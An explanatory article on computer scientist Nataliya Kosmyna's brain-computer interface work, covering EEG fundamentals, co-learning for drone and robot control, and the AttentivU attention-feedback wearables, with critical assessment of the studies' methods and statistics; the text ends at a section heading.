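# Nataliya Kosmyna and Her Research on Brain-Computer Interfaces

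## Her career and the technology she works on

Nataliya Kosmyna (also spelled Kos'myna) is a computer scientist who builds brain-computer interfaces, systems that measure brain activity and turn it into input a computer can use. She works at Google Research, and from 2017 to 2026 she worked at the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She became widely known in 2025 for a study in which she and her colleagues recorded students' brain activity while they wrote essays with and without ChatGPT. According to the MIT Media Lab, outlets including CNN and The New Yorker covered the study.

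In her earlier work, Kosmyna used brain signals to control drones and household devices, and later to alert people when their attention drifted. Nearly all of this work relied on electrodes resting on the scalp, as the essay study did, so the projects share that method's strengths and weaknesses.

### What electrodes on the scalp pick up

A brain-computer interface (BCI) consists of a sensor, software that searches the sensor's signal for a pattern, and an output. The output may be a command (switch on the lamp), feedback to the user (a buzz when attention drops), or an estimate of mental state that a researcher looks at afterwards.

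The sensor can sit inside or outside the skull. *Génération Jeunes Chercheuses* (2016), a Fondation L'Oréal booklet on young women scientists in France, profiles one researcher working on each type. Aziliz Lecomte, then a doctoral student in Toulouse, was designing brain implants, which could provide a finer signal but require surgery, and whose usual materials often provoke an immune reaction. Kosmyna was working with a headset. She has stayed with headsets and other wearables since, mostly for consumer uses, and so has had to accept a poorer signal.

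That signal is the electroencephalogram. When many thousands of neighbouring cells in the brain's outer layer receive input at the same moment, their small currents add up, and a little of the resulting voltage reaches the skin. Electroencephalography (EEG) records this voltage, typically tens of millionths of a volt, through electrodes on the scalp.

EEG's great advantage is its timing. The voltage at the scalp changes at almost the same instant as the currents in the brain, and an ordinary amplifier samples it hundreds of times a second. Functional magnetic resonance imaging instead tracks oxygen in the brain's blood, which lags the activity of the cells by several seconds. It also needs a machine that fills a room, while an EEG headset can be used in a classroom or a car.

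EEG is poor at locating activity within the brain. The skull conducts electricity poorly and spreads the voltage, so each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from a wide area. Many different arrangements of active cells could also produce exactly the same pattern on the scalp, so identifying the true one requires assumptions about where the sources are likely to lie. Deep structures such as the hippocampus, which is important for memory, contribute very little to the signal. Popular accounts tend to omit these limitations. In the description of *Your Brain on ChatGPT with Nataliya Kosmyna*, an episode of the science podcast StarTalk, people who used Google "lit up their visual cortex". That is a reasonable inference, because the visual cortex lies beneath the electrodes near the back of the head, but EEG directly measures only a difference in the signals at those electrodes.

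Movement is the third problem, and perhaps the worst in everyday use. A blink produces a voltage several times larger than the brain's own. Clenching the jaw or frowning adds muscle activity that overlaps with the faster brain rhythms, and walking shifts the electrodes against the skin. Researchers ask people to sit still, discard spoiled stretches of recording, or use software to subtract the interference, though the software never removes all of it. A BCI can even seem to work well because its software has learned to recognise muscle tension in the face instead of brain activity.

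Eye movements can also be useful. The front of the eyeball is electrically positive relative to the back, so electrodes near the eyes register a change whenever the eye turns. Recording this change is called electrooculography (EOG). The signal is mostly contamination to someone studying the brain, but it also shows blinks, and long, slow blinks are a good sign of drowsiness. As part of a project called AttentivU, Kosmyna and her colleagues built glasses for drivers. The title of their 2019 paper, listed by the MIT Media Lab, indicates that the glasses accommodate both EEG and EOG.

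Soon after winning a fellowship in 2016, Kosmyna told The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, that the technology she works on was error-prone and "only 60-75% accurate". Sometimes, she said, the object being controlled did not react at all, even though the user was imagining the right thing. She said the electrodes "cannot look into our brain" because skin and hair are in the way.

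### Frequency bands

A raw EEG trace looks like an irregular scribble. To make sense of it, researchers treat it as a sum of slow and fast waves and measure the strength of the waves in each frequency band. Theta runs from about 4 to 8 hertz (cycles per second), alpha from 8 to 12 and beta from 13 to 30, with delta below theta and gamma above beta. These boundaries are conventions that differ between studies, so two teams can compute somewhat different alpha values from the same recording.

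To calculate the power in a frequency band, software takes a short window of signal, say two seconds, and uses a Fourier transform to find the strength of the wave at each frequency. It squares those strengths and adds up the squares within the band. Then it slides the window forward and repeats the calculation.

Measuring band power reduces EEG's time resolution. A single theta wave at 4 hertz lasts a quarter of a second, and estimating theta power reliably takes several waves. So an attention score that uses band power tracks changes over seconds, however fast the electrodes sample.

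Interpreting the bands is harder. Alpha power rises at the back of the head when people close their eyes. Theta power over the front of the head tends to rise when people hold more in mind. Beta power tends to go with alertness, but it also changes when people move or prepare to move. These patterns are averages over many recordings. A rise in one person's alpha power is not enough to identify their state of mind, because drowsiness, closed eyes and some kinds of inward concentration can all cause it. An estimate of attention from band power needs other supporting evidence, such as the person's performance on a task.

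### Active and passive interfaces

Kosmyna has used EEG in two quite different ways. One is the active BCI, in which the user tries to send a command. Fondation L'Oréal's booklet describes this kind when it defines a BCI as direct and voluntary control of a computer system through the interpretation of brain activity. Its example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, using a BCI to switch on a light or raise the bed.

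Imagining movement is a common way to control a brain-computer interface. When someone imagines moving the right hand, a rhythm in the alpha range weakens over the area of the left hemisphere that controls that hand. In a training session, the system prompts the user to imagine different movements many times, and the software learns to tell the recordings apart. It then matches each new stretch of signal to one of the movements it has learned. Kosmyna told Fondation L'Oréal that users also need some training, or the system may recognise their signals poorly.

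Systems of this type choose from a short menu of options fixed in advance. They don't read thoughts in the ordinary sense, although one item in the Media Lab's news listing claims that a hat Kosmyna made in the style of the Sorting Hat from *Harry Potter* "can determine what a person is thinking about". How good a system's accuracy is depends heavily on the number of options. With two options, guessing succeeds half the time, and a system that is right 75 percent of the time conveys only about 0.19 bits of information per attempt, compared with one bit for a system that is always right. At 60 percent it conveys about 0.03 bits. With four options, 75 percent would be much better, at around 0.8 bits out of a possible two (assuming the errors fall evenly on the wrong options). Kosmyna's figure of 60 to 75 percent came without the number of options, so it is a rough guide at best.

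A passive BCI needs no deliberate input from the user. Its software estimates a state such as attention or fatigue while the person reads, drives or writes. Kosmyna makes much the same distinction in *Consumer Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the abstract of a talk from her MIT years, when she writes of "implicit or explicit sensing".

Kosmyna's profile page at Google Research, her new employer, includes the abstract of a paper that gives a good example of this technology. A person works on a mentally demanding task while a consumer headset tracks the power in several EEG bands. When the software detects a high workload, it pauses both the main robot assistant's incoming audio and its speech, while other AI agents continue their delegated work. Once the person's workload returns to baseline, the assistant delivers its queued message. The system is a closed loop because the measured state triggers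 a response meant to affect that same state. The results are preliminary and address only feasibility.

Kosmyna's career has moved steadily from active systems to passive ones, whose results are harder to verify. If a user tries to turn on a lamp with an active system and the lamp stays dark, everyone in the room can see the mistake. If a passive headset registers low attention, nobody has an independent measure of attention to compare it with. Researchers instead rely on substitutes, such as the difficulty of the task, test scores or the person's own report, and each of these can be wrong.

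### From Grenoble to Google

Kosmyna is from Ukraine. She moved to Grenoble at 20 on a scholarship from the French embassy and took a master's course in computer science, according to France Alumni's *The power of the mind*. She stayed for a doctorate at Université Grenoble Alpes, in a team that works on human-computer interaction. Her thesis was on co-learning, in which the user and the system train together. She defended it on 23 October 2015, according to the team's own page, IIHM's *Nataliya Kos'myna*, which is better evidence than the 2016 date given by France Alumni.

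Kosmyna then took a post-doctoral position in Rennes at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, where she worked in the Hybrid team, which specialises in virtual and augmented reality. She wanted to bring her methods to disabled patients who could not switch on a light or draw a curtain without help.

Kosmyna received two distinctions in this period, and both sound a little grander in short biographies than they were. The 2016 L'Oréal-UNESCO award was a French national fellowship for early-career scientists. The jury chose 17 doctoral students and 13 post-doctoral researchers from more than 1,000 applicants. This fellowship is separate from the international L'Oréal-UNESCO prize, which goes to a handful of senior scientists each year. In June 2017, MIT Technology Review included her among ten "Top French Talents". The magazine's *Innovators Under 35 France Gathering* (2017)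 explains that these were the French candidates for a European list of 35 innovators that followed in September.

She had also founded a company, Braini, in 2016, but sources differ on what it did. BNP Paribas, the bank that sponsored the 2017 competition, described Braini as a new type of helmet for moving objects through brain activity. Kosmyna's later speaker biography for the AWE technology conference, *Nataliya Kosmyna*, describes it as a consultancy in neuroscience and in AI for cognitive enhancement, with Microsoft and Total among its clients. The company may have changed its business.

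In 2017 she joined the Fluid Interfaces group at the MIT Media Lab. Pattie Maes, a professor of media technology known for her 1990s work on software agents, leads the group. It designs wearable devices and software intended to help people think, often focusing on attention, memory and learning. One of its better-known devices, AlterEgo, picks up faint muscle signals from the face and jaw when the wearer silently forms words. Kosmyna's AttentivU, which reacts to lapses of attention, fits the group's focus, as do her more recent projects. According to the MIT Media Lab page *AI and the Brain*, these projects aim to find out how AI tools affect the people who use them and whether an AI system could adjust itself to its user's current state.

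Her biography on the MIT Media Lab's site, *Nataliya Kos'myna*, lists her arrival at MIT in 2017 and her position as a research scientist from 2021 to 2026, but no title for the years between. She appears in the lab's news listing as a "postdoc" and a "Post-Doctoral Fellow", in one case beside an announcement for a 2019 conference. So she was a post-doctoral fellow around 2019, and very likely until her promotion in 2021.

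Kosmyna moved to Google in two steps. In March 2026, the ASU+GSV Summit, an education technology conference, listed her in its speaker biography, *Nataliya Kosmyna*, as both a research scientist at MIT and a visiting faculty researcher at Google. She joined Google full time later that year. Her MIT biography gives her Google title as senior research scientist, while Google's own profile lists her as a research scientist. Neither gives the month she joined. A Media Lab project page still listed her as a research scientist in July, but such pages are often out of date, so it doesn't establish when she moved.

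For the same reason, many web pages, including the one for the StarTalk episode, still present her as an MIT researcher, although her main post is at Google. In November 2026, the heading of her Media Lab profile read "Past Member" and "Former Research Affiliate", but the biography below it described her as a current affiliate of Fluid Interfaces.

The Harvard Radcliffe Institute, which brings scholars and artists to Harvard for a year, chose her as a fellow for 2026–27. Her project there concerns how smartphones, TikTok and generative AI reshape cognition, creativity and human agency, according to Harvard Magazine's *Radcliffe Institute Announces 2026-2027 Fellows*. Her Google and MIT biographies do not mention the fellowship, so it is unclear whether she took it up alongside the new job.

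Those biographies do include her service as one of 24 experts who helped UNESCO draft its recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. They also contain some claims that rest on her word alone, such as that her systems and art projects have gone into classrooms and hospitals, into low Earth orbit and to the Moon. She also says how many people have tried them: more than 4,000 between 2015 and 2019 in the AWE biography, more than 16,000 by March 2026 in the one for the ASU+GSV Summit, and more than 18,000 by November 2026 in the one at the MIT Media Lab. None of the three biographies breaks the figure down by project or event. Since they mention showing the projects to the general public, many of these people probably wore a headset for a few minutes at a demonstration rather than taking part in an experiment.

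## Controlling machines with imagined actions

An active BCI requires ten minutes to two months of practice before someone can use it, according to *Towards Brain Computer Interfaces for Recreational Activities* (Kos'Myna, Tarpin-Bernard and Rivet, 2015). Kosmyna's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Co-learning in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, addressed that delay.

Training takes a long time because brain signals vary greatly between people and within one person. In *A conceptual space for EEG-based brain-computer interfaces*, Kosmyna and Lécuyer (2019) call the process tedious compared with using a keyboard or tablet, which needs no training.

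In an early study, published in 2013, Kosmyna and Franck Tarpin-Bernard examined a puzzle game in which players selected and rotated tiles using both brain signals and eye tracking, on affordable consumer hardware. They found the BCI interesting but "very tiring and imprecise", according to the abstract on the website of the Laboratory of Informatics of Grenoble, and thought it might work better as an optional addition to other controls.

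### Co-learning

In most active BCIs, feedback goes only from the system to the users, who see how it has classified their signal and try to do better. Co-learning lets users correct the system as well. Kos'myna, Tarpin-Bernard and Rivet (2015) tested co-learning in a simple shooter game in *Adding Human Learning in Brain Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*. Their 2013 plan was to use a neural network to combine the results of several classifiers, but by 2015 they had settled on a much simpler method that can start from a single example of each command.

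In *Operationalization of Conceptual Imagery for BCIs*, Kosmyna, Tarpin-Bernard and Rivet record the EEG with sixteen electrodes. Software cuts the signal into overlapping one-second pieces and keeps only the frequencies between 8 and 25 hertz. It separates the sources mixed at each electrode using independent component analysis, which searches for weighted combinations of the electrode signals that are as statistically independent as possible. A blink, for example, ends up mostly in one component and the useful rhythm in others. The system computes ten components and averages five successive pieces to reduce noise.

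The next step is minimum distance classification. The software measures how far the new signal is from a stored example of each command and picks the command with the nearest example. In an invented example, far simpler than the real system, the software keeps just two numbers per signal, the alpha power over the left and right sides of the head. The stored example is (4, 8) for imagining the right hand and (8, 4) for imagining the left. If a new signal is (5, 7), its distance is √(1² + 1²), about 1.4, from the right-hand example and √(3² + 3²), about 4.2, from the left-hand example, so the software picks the right hand.

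Later the user gets tired, and imagining the right hand now produces (7, 6). That is 3.6 from the right-hand example but only 2.2 from the left-hand one, so the software picks the wrong hand. The user reports the mistake, and the software stores two more pairs of examples, right hand first: (6, 7) and (9, 3), then (7, 7) and (10, 4). If (7, 6) comes up again, it is still closer to the left-hand example in the original pair, but it is closer to the right-hand example in both new pairs, so the software picks the right hand by majority.

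The real system compares whole stretches of signal across its components. Each starting example takes 3.75 seconds to record, so a user with two commands and a resting state can begin after about 15 seconds if they accept mediocre accuracy. They can add more examples if the results are too poor. To stop the output from flickering between commands, the software changes it only after four identical results in a row. In the shooter game, a live display also placed each result inside a polygon that represented the available commands, which gave players more information than just whether the result was right or wrong.

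### Flying a drone

The title of the team's first drone demonstration, in 2014, referred to control "within 5 minutes". According to the review *Progress in EEG-Based Brain Robot Interaction Systems*, the user only had to make a small quadcopter take off, fly straight to a target and land. A few months later the team added a course of hoops.

In 2015, Kos'Myna and colleagues ran a more demanding test. They repeated an existing drone experiment that had used operant conditioning, in which users learn by trial and error to produce the brain pattern that the system rewards. The team compared this method with co-learning over a day, a week and a month of practice. Performance with operant conditioning stayed between 60 and 70 percent before reaching 80 percent after a month. Co-learning reached about 75 percent within a week.

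This suggests that co-learning gets people flying sooner, but the abstract doesn't give the number of participants or define "performance", which could mean correctly recognised commands or completed manoeuvres. A lead of 5 to 15 points would be much more convincing with fifty pilots than with five. The abstract also has no one-month figure for co-learning, so it is unclear whether those users kept improving. The team cautiously concluded that co-learning suits recreation, while operant conditioning suits people who care most about performance. That second group would often include disabled patients, whom Kosmyna also hoped to help.

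### Imagined objects and training inside a game

Imagining a hand movement is a natural way to steer left or right, but it has no obvious connection with switching on a lamp. Kosmyna and colleagues therefore asked in their conceptual imagery study whether a person could select an object by thinking of it.

Twenty people, all with some BCI experience, played one of two games. Ten helped Little Red Riding Hood by imagining a rabbit or a werewolf, which the researchers treated as closely related concepts. The other ten played a herder and imagined a goat to catch it or a fire to make camp. The system ran continuously and had to recognise rest as well. Accuracy was 70.12 percent for the close pair and 75.62 percent for the more distant pair, goat and fire. Since a turn ended as soon as the system detected something other than rest, guessing would have been right about half the time.

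The study supports the claim that such a system can work at all. Its evidence that distant concepts are easier to tell apart is much weaker, because the two groups were different people and each group tried only one pair of concepts. Everyone played 16 turns, so if the percentages are shares of turns, the groups differed by about nine correct turns out of 160 each. Chance could easily produce that difference, although the paper reports it as statistically significant. The average response times, 2.5 seconds for the close pair and 1.2 for the distant one, are also hard to reconcile with software that classifies once a second and waits for four matching results.

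Another problem with the herder game is that the sky darkened whenever the player was supposed to imagine a fire. Because the electrodes sat over the visual areas at the back of the head, the system may have picked up the change on the screen as well as the imagined fire.

Kosmyna's other game experiment dealt with the boredom of training. In *Conceptual Priming for In-game BCI Training* (2015), she and the same two colleagues compared standard training with two versions built into a game. One gave the training instructions openly. The other disguised them through priming, meaning hints in the game that brought the right idea to mind. Thirty-six people took part and rated the experience on a questionnaire with a maximum score of 4. The abstract on the Laboratory of Informatics of Grenoble site gives these results:

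| Type of training | Flow | Immersion |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.79 | 1.52 |
| In the game, open instructions | 2.78 | 2.67 |
| In the game, disguised instructions | 3.27 | 3.12 |

These large differences make a good case for hiding the drill inside the game, but they are little evidence of how well players could control the system. Players felt about equally competent under all three conditions, at around 3 out of 4, and the abstract doesn't report how accurately the trained system then worked. The approach was still in use in 2025, when *BrainForm* (Romani, Zanoni and colleagues) used the same questionnaire for a training game built around visual stimulation and found strongly positive scores for flow and competence.

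### Visual imagery at Inria

At Inria in Rennes, Kosmyna studied imagined objects again, this time separating looking at an object from imagining it. Around 20 percent of people never gain effective control of a BCI through imagined movement, and she and her colleagues wanted to offer them an alternative. In *Attending to Visual Stimuli versus Performing Visual Imagery as a Control Strategy* (2018), Kosmyna, Lindgren and Lécuyer tested 26 people, 20 of whom had never used a BCI. In each trial, participants looked at a picture of a flower or a hammer for four seconds, imagined it for four seconds in front of a blank screen, and then rested.

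Software could distinguish imagining a picture from resting with 77 percent accuracy, and from looking at the picture with 71 percent. Alpha power was clearly higher while people imagined the picture than while they looked at it. But the software identified which picture a person was imagining with only 52 percent accuracy, close to chance. Only three of the 26 people exceeded 65 percent, the level the researchers used to rule out guessing.

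So the EEG showed that someone was picturing an object but hardly ever which object. That casts doubt on the earlier result with goats and fires. The 2018 paper puts the earlier accuracies at about 65 and 70 percent, below the published figures, and groups that study with others in which people looked at objects instead of imagining them. Comparing the two studies is not quite fair, since the earlier players had BCI experience and most of the Rennes participants were beginners with only one session. A weakness of the Rennes experiment was that looking, imagining and resting always came in the same order, so traces of one stage could have carried over into the next. Kosmyna and colleagues checked for slow drift in the signal and found little effect, but still recommended a new experiment with the order randomised.

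Even the easier task may have benefited from the picture shown before it. *Evaluating the Feasibility of Visual Imagery for an EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interface* found that software classifies imagery more easily when a person has just seen the image than when they recall it from long-term memory. Someone at home who wants coffee would have to picture it from long-term memory.

With Anatole Lécuyer, Kosmyna also classified 40 existing BCI systems and looked for reasons so few people use them. One reason, they argued, is that the commands are not self-revealing. A user can see that a button is meant to be pressed but can't tell from a headset what to imagine.

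### The quadruped robot

Her best-known control project since then avoids both difficulties. The user only has to either produce one recognisable mental state or rest, and a phone app shows when to do each. In *A Brain-Controlled Quadruped Robot*, published in the 2024 volume of *Sensors*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and Hmaidan (2023) connected the AttentivU glasses to Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot that then cost about $130,000. The glasses have two EEG electrodes near the ears and two EOG electrodes on the nose pads, and take less than two minutes to put on.

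The app presents a question, such as whether Spot should go to the kitchen, then counts down ten seconds for "yes" and, after a short break, ten seconds for "no". The user does difficult sums, such as 128 × 56, during the countdown for the answer they want and rests during the other. A "yes" starts a prepared sequence in which Spot walks to another part of the room, takes a picture, or fetches a toy or a chair. The researchers' own software, running on a phone and on cloud servers, then takes over and guides Spot through a laboratory they had mapped beforehand, using images and depth data from both the robot and the phone.

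The researchers chose arithmetic after a pilot with three people, one of whom had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Arithmetic gave live accuracies of 64 to 73 percent, better overall than word association or imagining a melody. A neural network classified stored recordings of the arithmetic task with 88 to 91 percent accuracy, but its accuracy on live signals was only 62 to 66 percent. Many published BCI accuracies come from stored recordings, so they may overstate how well the systems work live.

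Only two people, both healthy and experienced with BCIs, went on to control the robot. Their accuracy was 74.5 percent in training and then 100 percent over 30 cued answers each. The researchers do not explain the increase. When the participants chose their own answers, accuracy was 83.4 percent, the figure given in the abstract. Each person gave 12 answers, so about 20 of 24 were correct, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65 to 93 percent. The researchers learned the intended answer by asking the person after each run, when Spot had already moved or stayed put. They call all the findings preliminary.

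It is also slow. One answer takes at least 26 seconds and, at that accuracy, conveys about 0.35 bits, so the user transmits less than one bit a minute. Kosmyna and colleagues estimate that BCIs that rely on flashing lights or sounds can reach 60 bits a minute. Speed may matter less to someone who cannot move or speak, but such a person could ask Spot for water only if one of the app's questions happened to be about it.

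The researchers wanted a system for people who can't control their gaze and so can't use most of the faster methods. But their software can use eye and head movements as well as EEG, and the paper doesn't report how much each contributes. A person's eyes may well behave differently during hard sums than at rest. Until someone tests the robot with paralysed users, how accurate it would remain is uncertain.

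### Control without surgery in 2025 and 2026

The obstacles Kosmyna described in her doctoral work remain. *Motor Imagery Teleoperation of a Mobile Robot Using a Low-Cost Brain-Computer Interface* (2024) lists tiring training sessions, brain patterns that vary between people and from day to day, and the expense of adding electrodes to improve accuracy. Many studies of robots controlled by imagined movement still use only one or two commands, such as turning left or right, and test them within a single day.

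Implants require brain surgery, but they allow much finer control than just taking off, flying in a straight line and landing. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control*, published in January 2025, a person with paralysis flew a virtual quadcopter by attempting finger movements, each of which controlled a different direction of flight.

Researchers are still looking for mental tasks that produce a clearer signal at the scalp, for people who want to avoid surgery. In one established method, a light flickering at a fixed rate evokes a matching rhythm in the visual areas of the brain, but the user has to keep looking at the light. For patients who cannot do this, Priori, Ricci and colleagues (2026) explore control by an imagined flicker in *A visual imagery paradigm for BCI strategies using imagined flickering patterns*.

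## AttentivU, a wearable that responds to lost attention

AttentivU is a passive BCI, which means it relies on signals the brain produces without deliberate effort. A student can therefore use it while listening to a lecture, whereas flying a drone by imagining movements takes the pilot's full concentration. The device estimates how engaged the wearer is and gives a small nudge, such as a vibration or a sound, when the estimate drops. Its development began in 2016, according to MIT Open Learning's *MIT Integrated Learning Initiative Project Focuses on Focus*. Kosmyna joined MIT the following year.

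Most earlier systems that measured engagement in classrooms reported it to a teacher or presenter. In *AttentivU*, Kosmyna and Maes (2019) sent it back to the listener, which made the system a closed loop. This feedback was meant to change the listener's mental state, whereas in co-learning it had helped users send clearer commands.

### From the forehead to the scarf

The 2019 prototype consisted of a headband and a scarf. The headband was BrainCo's Focus 1, a consumer product with one measuring electrode in the middle of the forehead and two supporting electrodes near the left ear. It took 160 samples a second and sent them to a computer over Wi-Fi.

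Software on the computer filtered out interference from the power supply, kept only the frequencies between 4 and 20 hertz, and clipped large spikes, which tend to come from movement. It then averaged the power in each frequency band over a sliding five-second window. Kosmyna and Maes set theta at 4 to 7 hertz, alpha at 7 to 11 and beta at 11 to 20, so their beta band stopped well short of the usual 30. From these the software calculated the engagement index:

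E = beta / (alpha + theta)

Alan Pope and colleagues at NASA devised this index in the 1990s for research on automated cockpits. It is based on the idea that beta power rises when someone works at a mental task, while alpha and theta power rise as alertness falls.

The software smoothed the index with a moving average that gave recent windows more weight, and produced one value every 15 seconds. That value means little by itself, because one person's ordinary level may be another's maximum. Each wearer therefore began with a calibration of about five minutes, sitting with eyes closed, then with eyes open, then doing sums and matching pictures. This gave a personal minimum and maximum, which the software used to turn E into a score from 0 to 100:

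score = (E − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) × 100

If the score stayed low (30 or below) for at least 15 seconds, two small motors below the wearer's collarbones vibrated for one second. Kosmyna and Maes chose vibration because a student in a classroom already has plenty to look at and listen to.

In an invented example, a student has a beta power of 6, an alpha power of 4 and a theta power of 6, so E is 6/10, or 0.6. If calibration gave a range of 0.4 to 1.2, the score is (0.6 − 0.4) / (1.2 − 0.4) × 100, or 25, and the scarf vibrates if the score stays that low. A second student with the same E but a range of 0.2 to 0.8 scores 67, and the scarf doesn't vibrate. A poor calibration can therefore make the device vibrate when a person is attentive or fail to vibrate when they are sleepy.

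The smoothing and the 15-second rule prevent many false alarms, but they also delay the buzz, which may come half a minute after someone's mind has wandered. By then, a lecturer could have finished a step of an argument.

### Two experiments with lectures

For the first experiment, Kosmyna and Maes recruited 39 adults but excluded three who moved too much, leaving 36 for analysis. Everyone watched three video lectures, on neural networks, Bitcoin and DNA cloning, and took a ten-question test straight after each. During one lecture the scarf responded to the engagement score. During another it vibrated every few minutes regardless of the score, and during the remaining one it never vibrated. The researchers rotated the combinations, so 12 people saw each lecture under each condition.

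In the second experiment, 12 students wore the system together in a university lecture hall during three weekly live lectures on virtual reality. Each student stayed in the same condition throughout, with four in each group. This time the researchers didn't explain why the scarf might vibrate or mention a test beforehand.

| Average result | True feedback | Random feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
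| Engagement score, video lectures (0–100) | 51.7 | 35.3 | 28.1 |
| Test score, video lectures (out of 10) | 7.3 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Test score, live lectures (out of 10) | 6.9 | 3.7 | 2.7 |

The random condition is the best feature of the design, because a scarf that vibrates occasionally might keep people alert even if the vibrations are unrelated to their brain activity. Random vibration did seem to help a little. On the video tests, true feedback had a three-point advantage over no feedback and an advantage of about two points over random vibration.

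Even those two points may not all come from good timing. The true-feedback condition may have involved more vibrations, because someone whose score stayed low could get another within a minute, while the random vibrations followed a set schedule. A stricter control would have replayed one person's vibrations to someone else, so that the number was the same and only the timing relative to the wearer's attention differed.

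Kosmyna and Maes call both experiments double-blind, but some people in the first one worked out what was happening. They knew the scarf might vibrate if their engagement dropped. One participant deliberately stopped paying attention during the first lecture and felt a buzz, then did the same in the last lecture, felt nothing, and guessed that the settings had changed. People who think the device is off may not try as hard, which would lower their test scores even if the feedback had no effect on the others. Seven participants also said that knowing the system was monitoring them made them pay closer attention.

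The engagement scores are weaker evidence than the test scores because the same index triggered the vibrations and served as the outcome. A sudden buzz, a frown or a tensed jaw can change the EEG for a few seconds, which could raise the score even if the person still isn't paying attention.

The published statistics also have problems. The standard errors for the first experiment's engagement scores are the size expected from nine measurements, not 36. In the no-feedback condition, people rated their engagement at an average of 1.02 on a scale of 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.046, which is too small to come from individual whole-number ratings. These figures probably describe averages of some kind, so they don't show how much people varied. Kosmyna and Maes also report a significance test for the engagement scores but none for the test scores, which matter more.

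The first experiment still gives some reason to think that a well-timed buzz helps adults follow a difficult video. The real benefit is probably well below three points out of ten, because a gain that large would be extraordinary for any teaching method. The second experiment adds little, because with four students in a group, one or two who were good at the subject could account for much of the difference. Kosmyna and Maes treat it as a proof of concept.

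They also say that they measured only "momentary learning performance". They did not test anyone a week or a month later. They don't know whether the device uses up a person's "reserve of attention" faster, or whether long-term use would strengthen the ability to concentrate without it or weaken it, perhaps because wearers come to rely on the scarf to notice their own daydreaming.

### Does the index measure attention?

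Kosmyna and Maes tested the index in a pilot with three people, who watched a 25-minute lecture on the mathematics of signals. Four times, a recorded voice told them to think about something else, such as a recent conversation with their family. Their scores dropped about 15 seconds after the instructions. This is encouraging, but the participants also had clickers to press whenever their minds wandered, and the researchers report no comparison between the clicks and the scores. That comparison would have been a more realistic test, because in ordinary use people's minds wander without a prompt.

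Research on tired drivers offers some independent support. Alpha and theta power tend to rise during long, monotonous drives, along with other signs of sleepiness such as drooping eyelids, and a rise in either lowers the index. However, beta power can also rise. If all three rise by the same proportion, the index doesn't change, and the system misses the sleepiness.

Another problem is that hard thinking tends to raise frontal theta power, and AttentivU's one measuring electrode sat on the forehead. A student struggling with a formula could therefore score lower than one who had given up on it. Pope and colleagues recorded from the top and back of the head, so their results may not apply to a forehead sensor, which also picks up more interference from blinks and frowns.

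The calibration may also distort the score. The low end of a person's range may partly reflect the extra alpha power that comes with closed eyes rather than lost attention, and the high end may reflect mental arithmetic. In the first experiment, the average score without feedback was 28, which the system classes as low, although the researchers had told participants to stay as attentive as possible. The participants may have been bored, but it is at least as likely that listening quietly to a lecture produces brain activity more like rest than like mental arithmetic.

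A low score is therefore probably better evidence of drowsiness than of a wandering mind. Kosmyna and Maes accept that detection needs more work, and suggest that accounting for a person's daily mood or eye movements might improve it.

### From a headband to glasses

Participants liked the scarf better than the headband, which several wanted to be slimmer and lighter. Kosmyna had already begun to look for something people might wear in public. In *AttentivU* (2018), Kosmyna, Sarawgi and Maes describe trying the feedback method with glasses on six adults in a laboratory. They then built their own pair, which combined EEG with EOG.

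The review *Smart Wearable EEG Devices* points out that glasses can record only where the frame touches the head, but considers them well suited to monitoring attention during the day. It also notes that EOG helps separate brain activity from interference caused by the eyes.

The best-known test of the glasses was in a driving simulator. The abstract of *AttentivU* (Kosmyna, Morris and colleagues, 2019) describes silver electrodes that need no gel and a speaker that plays a warning sound through the bones of the head. It reports a test with 20 drivers to evaluate the quality of the signal. MIT Media Lab's *AttentivU* page on driving describes a more ambitious test, in which more than 30 tired people drove overnight while the glasses reminded them to watch the road. The two accounts may describe different stages of the same work. Neither reports whether the reminders made people drive better.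 The glasses would also have to compete with infrared cameras, which some cars already use to follow the driver's eyes and which the driver doesn't have to wear.

In a short conference paper, also titled *AttentivU*, Kosmyna, Morris and colleagues (2019) introduce the glasses and report tests of "this device" with over 80 people in workplaces and classrooms. But in November of that year, Kosmyna and Maes wrote that the glasses combining EEG and EOG had not yet been tested in learning environments. The 80 must therefore include many people who wore earlier versions, and the gains in test scores came from experiments with the headband and scarf.

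Since then AttentivU has become the name of a family of sensors. Kosmyna, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Internal and External Attention in AR using Brain Computer Interfaces*, ran a pilot study with augmented reality, which overlays digital images on the wearer's surroundings. They wanted to distinguish attention to those surroundings from attention to the wearer's own thoughts. Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2024), in *Are you still watching?*, studied the same question with brain-sensing glasses. MIT Media Lab's *AttentivU* publication list also includes a 2024 pair of glasses that adds near-infrared light, which tracks oxygen in the blood near the surface of the brain, to estimate mental workload.

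In May 2022, six people wore the glasses on a parabolic flight, in which an aircraft follows an arc that leaves its passengers briefly weightless. Kosmyna, Hails and colleagues (2023), in *Using Wearable Brain Sensing Glasses during Zero-G Flight for Hyperscanning*, recorded all six at once. Alpha, beta and theta power were all lower in weightlessness than in simulated lunar or Martian gravity. The flight showed that the glasses can record in these conditions. It is much weaker evidence about how weightlessness affects the brain, because movement, excitement or sickness may also have affected the recordings. The study didn't test feedback on attention.

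MIT Media Lab's related project with Massachusetts General Hospital, the *Personalized Performance-Optimization Platform*, is meant to help astronauts by adjusting light, sound and vibration to their mental state. The project page gives hypotheses and a plan to test them in a sealed habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center, but no results.

For people with ALS, Kosmyna's group went back to using the technology to send messages. MIT Media Lab's *Brain Switch* describes a wearable EEG system that lets someone tell a carer, through a phone app, that they need eye drops or want to change position. The system is supposed to work without muscle or eye movement. MIT Open Learning reports that people with advanced ALS already use AttentivU to communicate, but neither account gives the number of users or the error rate.

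The published evidence is much more limited. In the pilot for the robot experiment, the participant with ALS had the highest accuracy with mental arithmetic, 73 percent. Kosmyna and colleagues thought the patient's stillness might have produced a cleaner signal. This is encouraging for a group that most needs such a device, but the result comes from one patient, and an error rate of about one in four is high for someone asking for help.

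### Who gets to see the score

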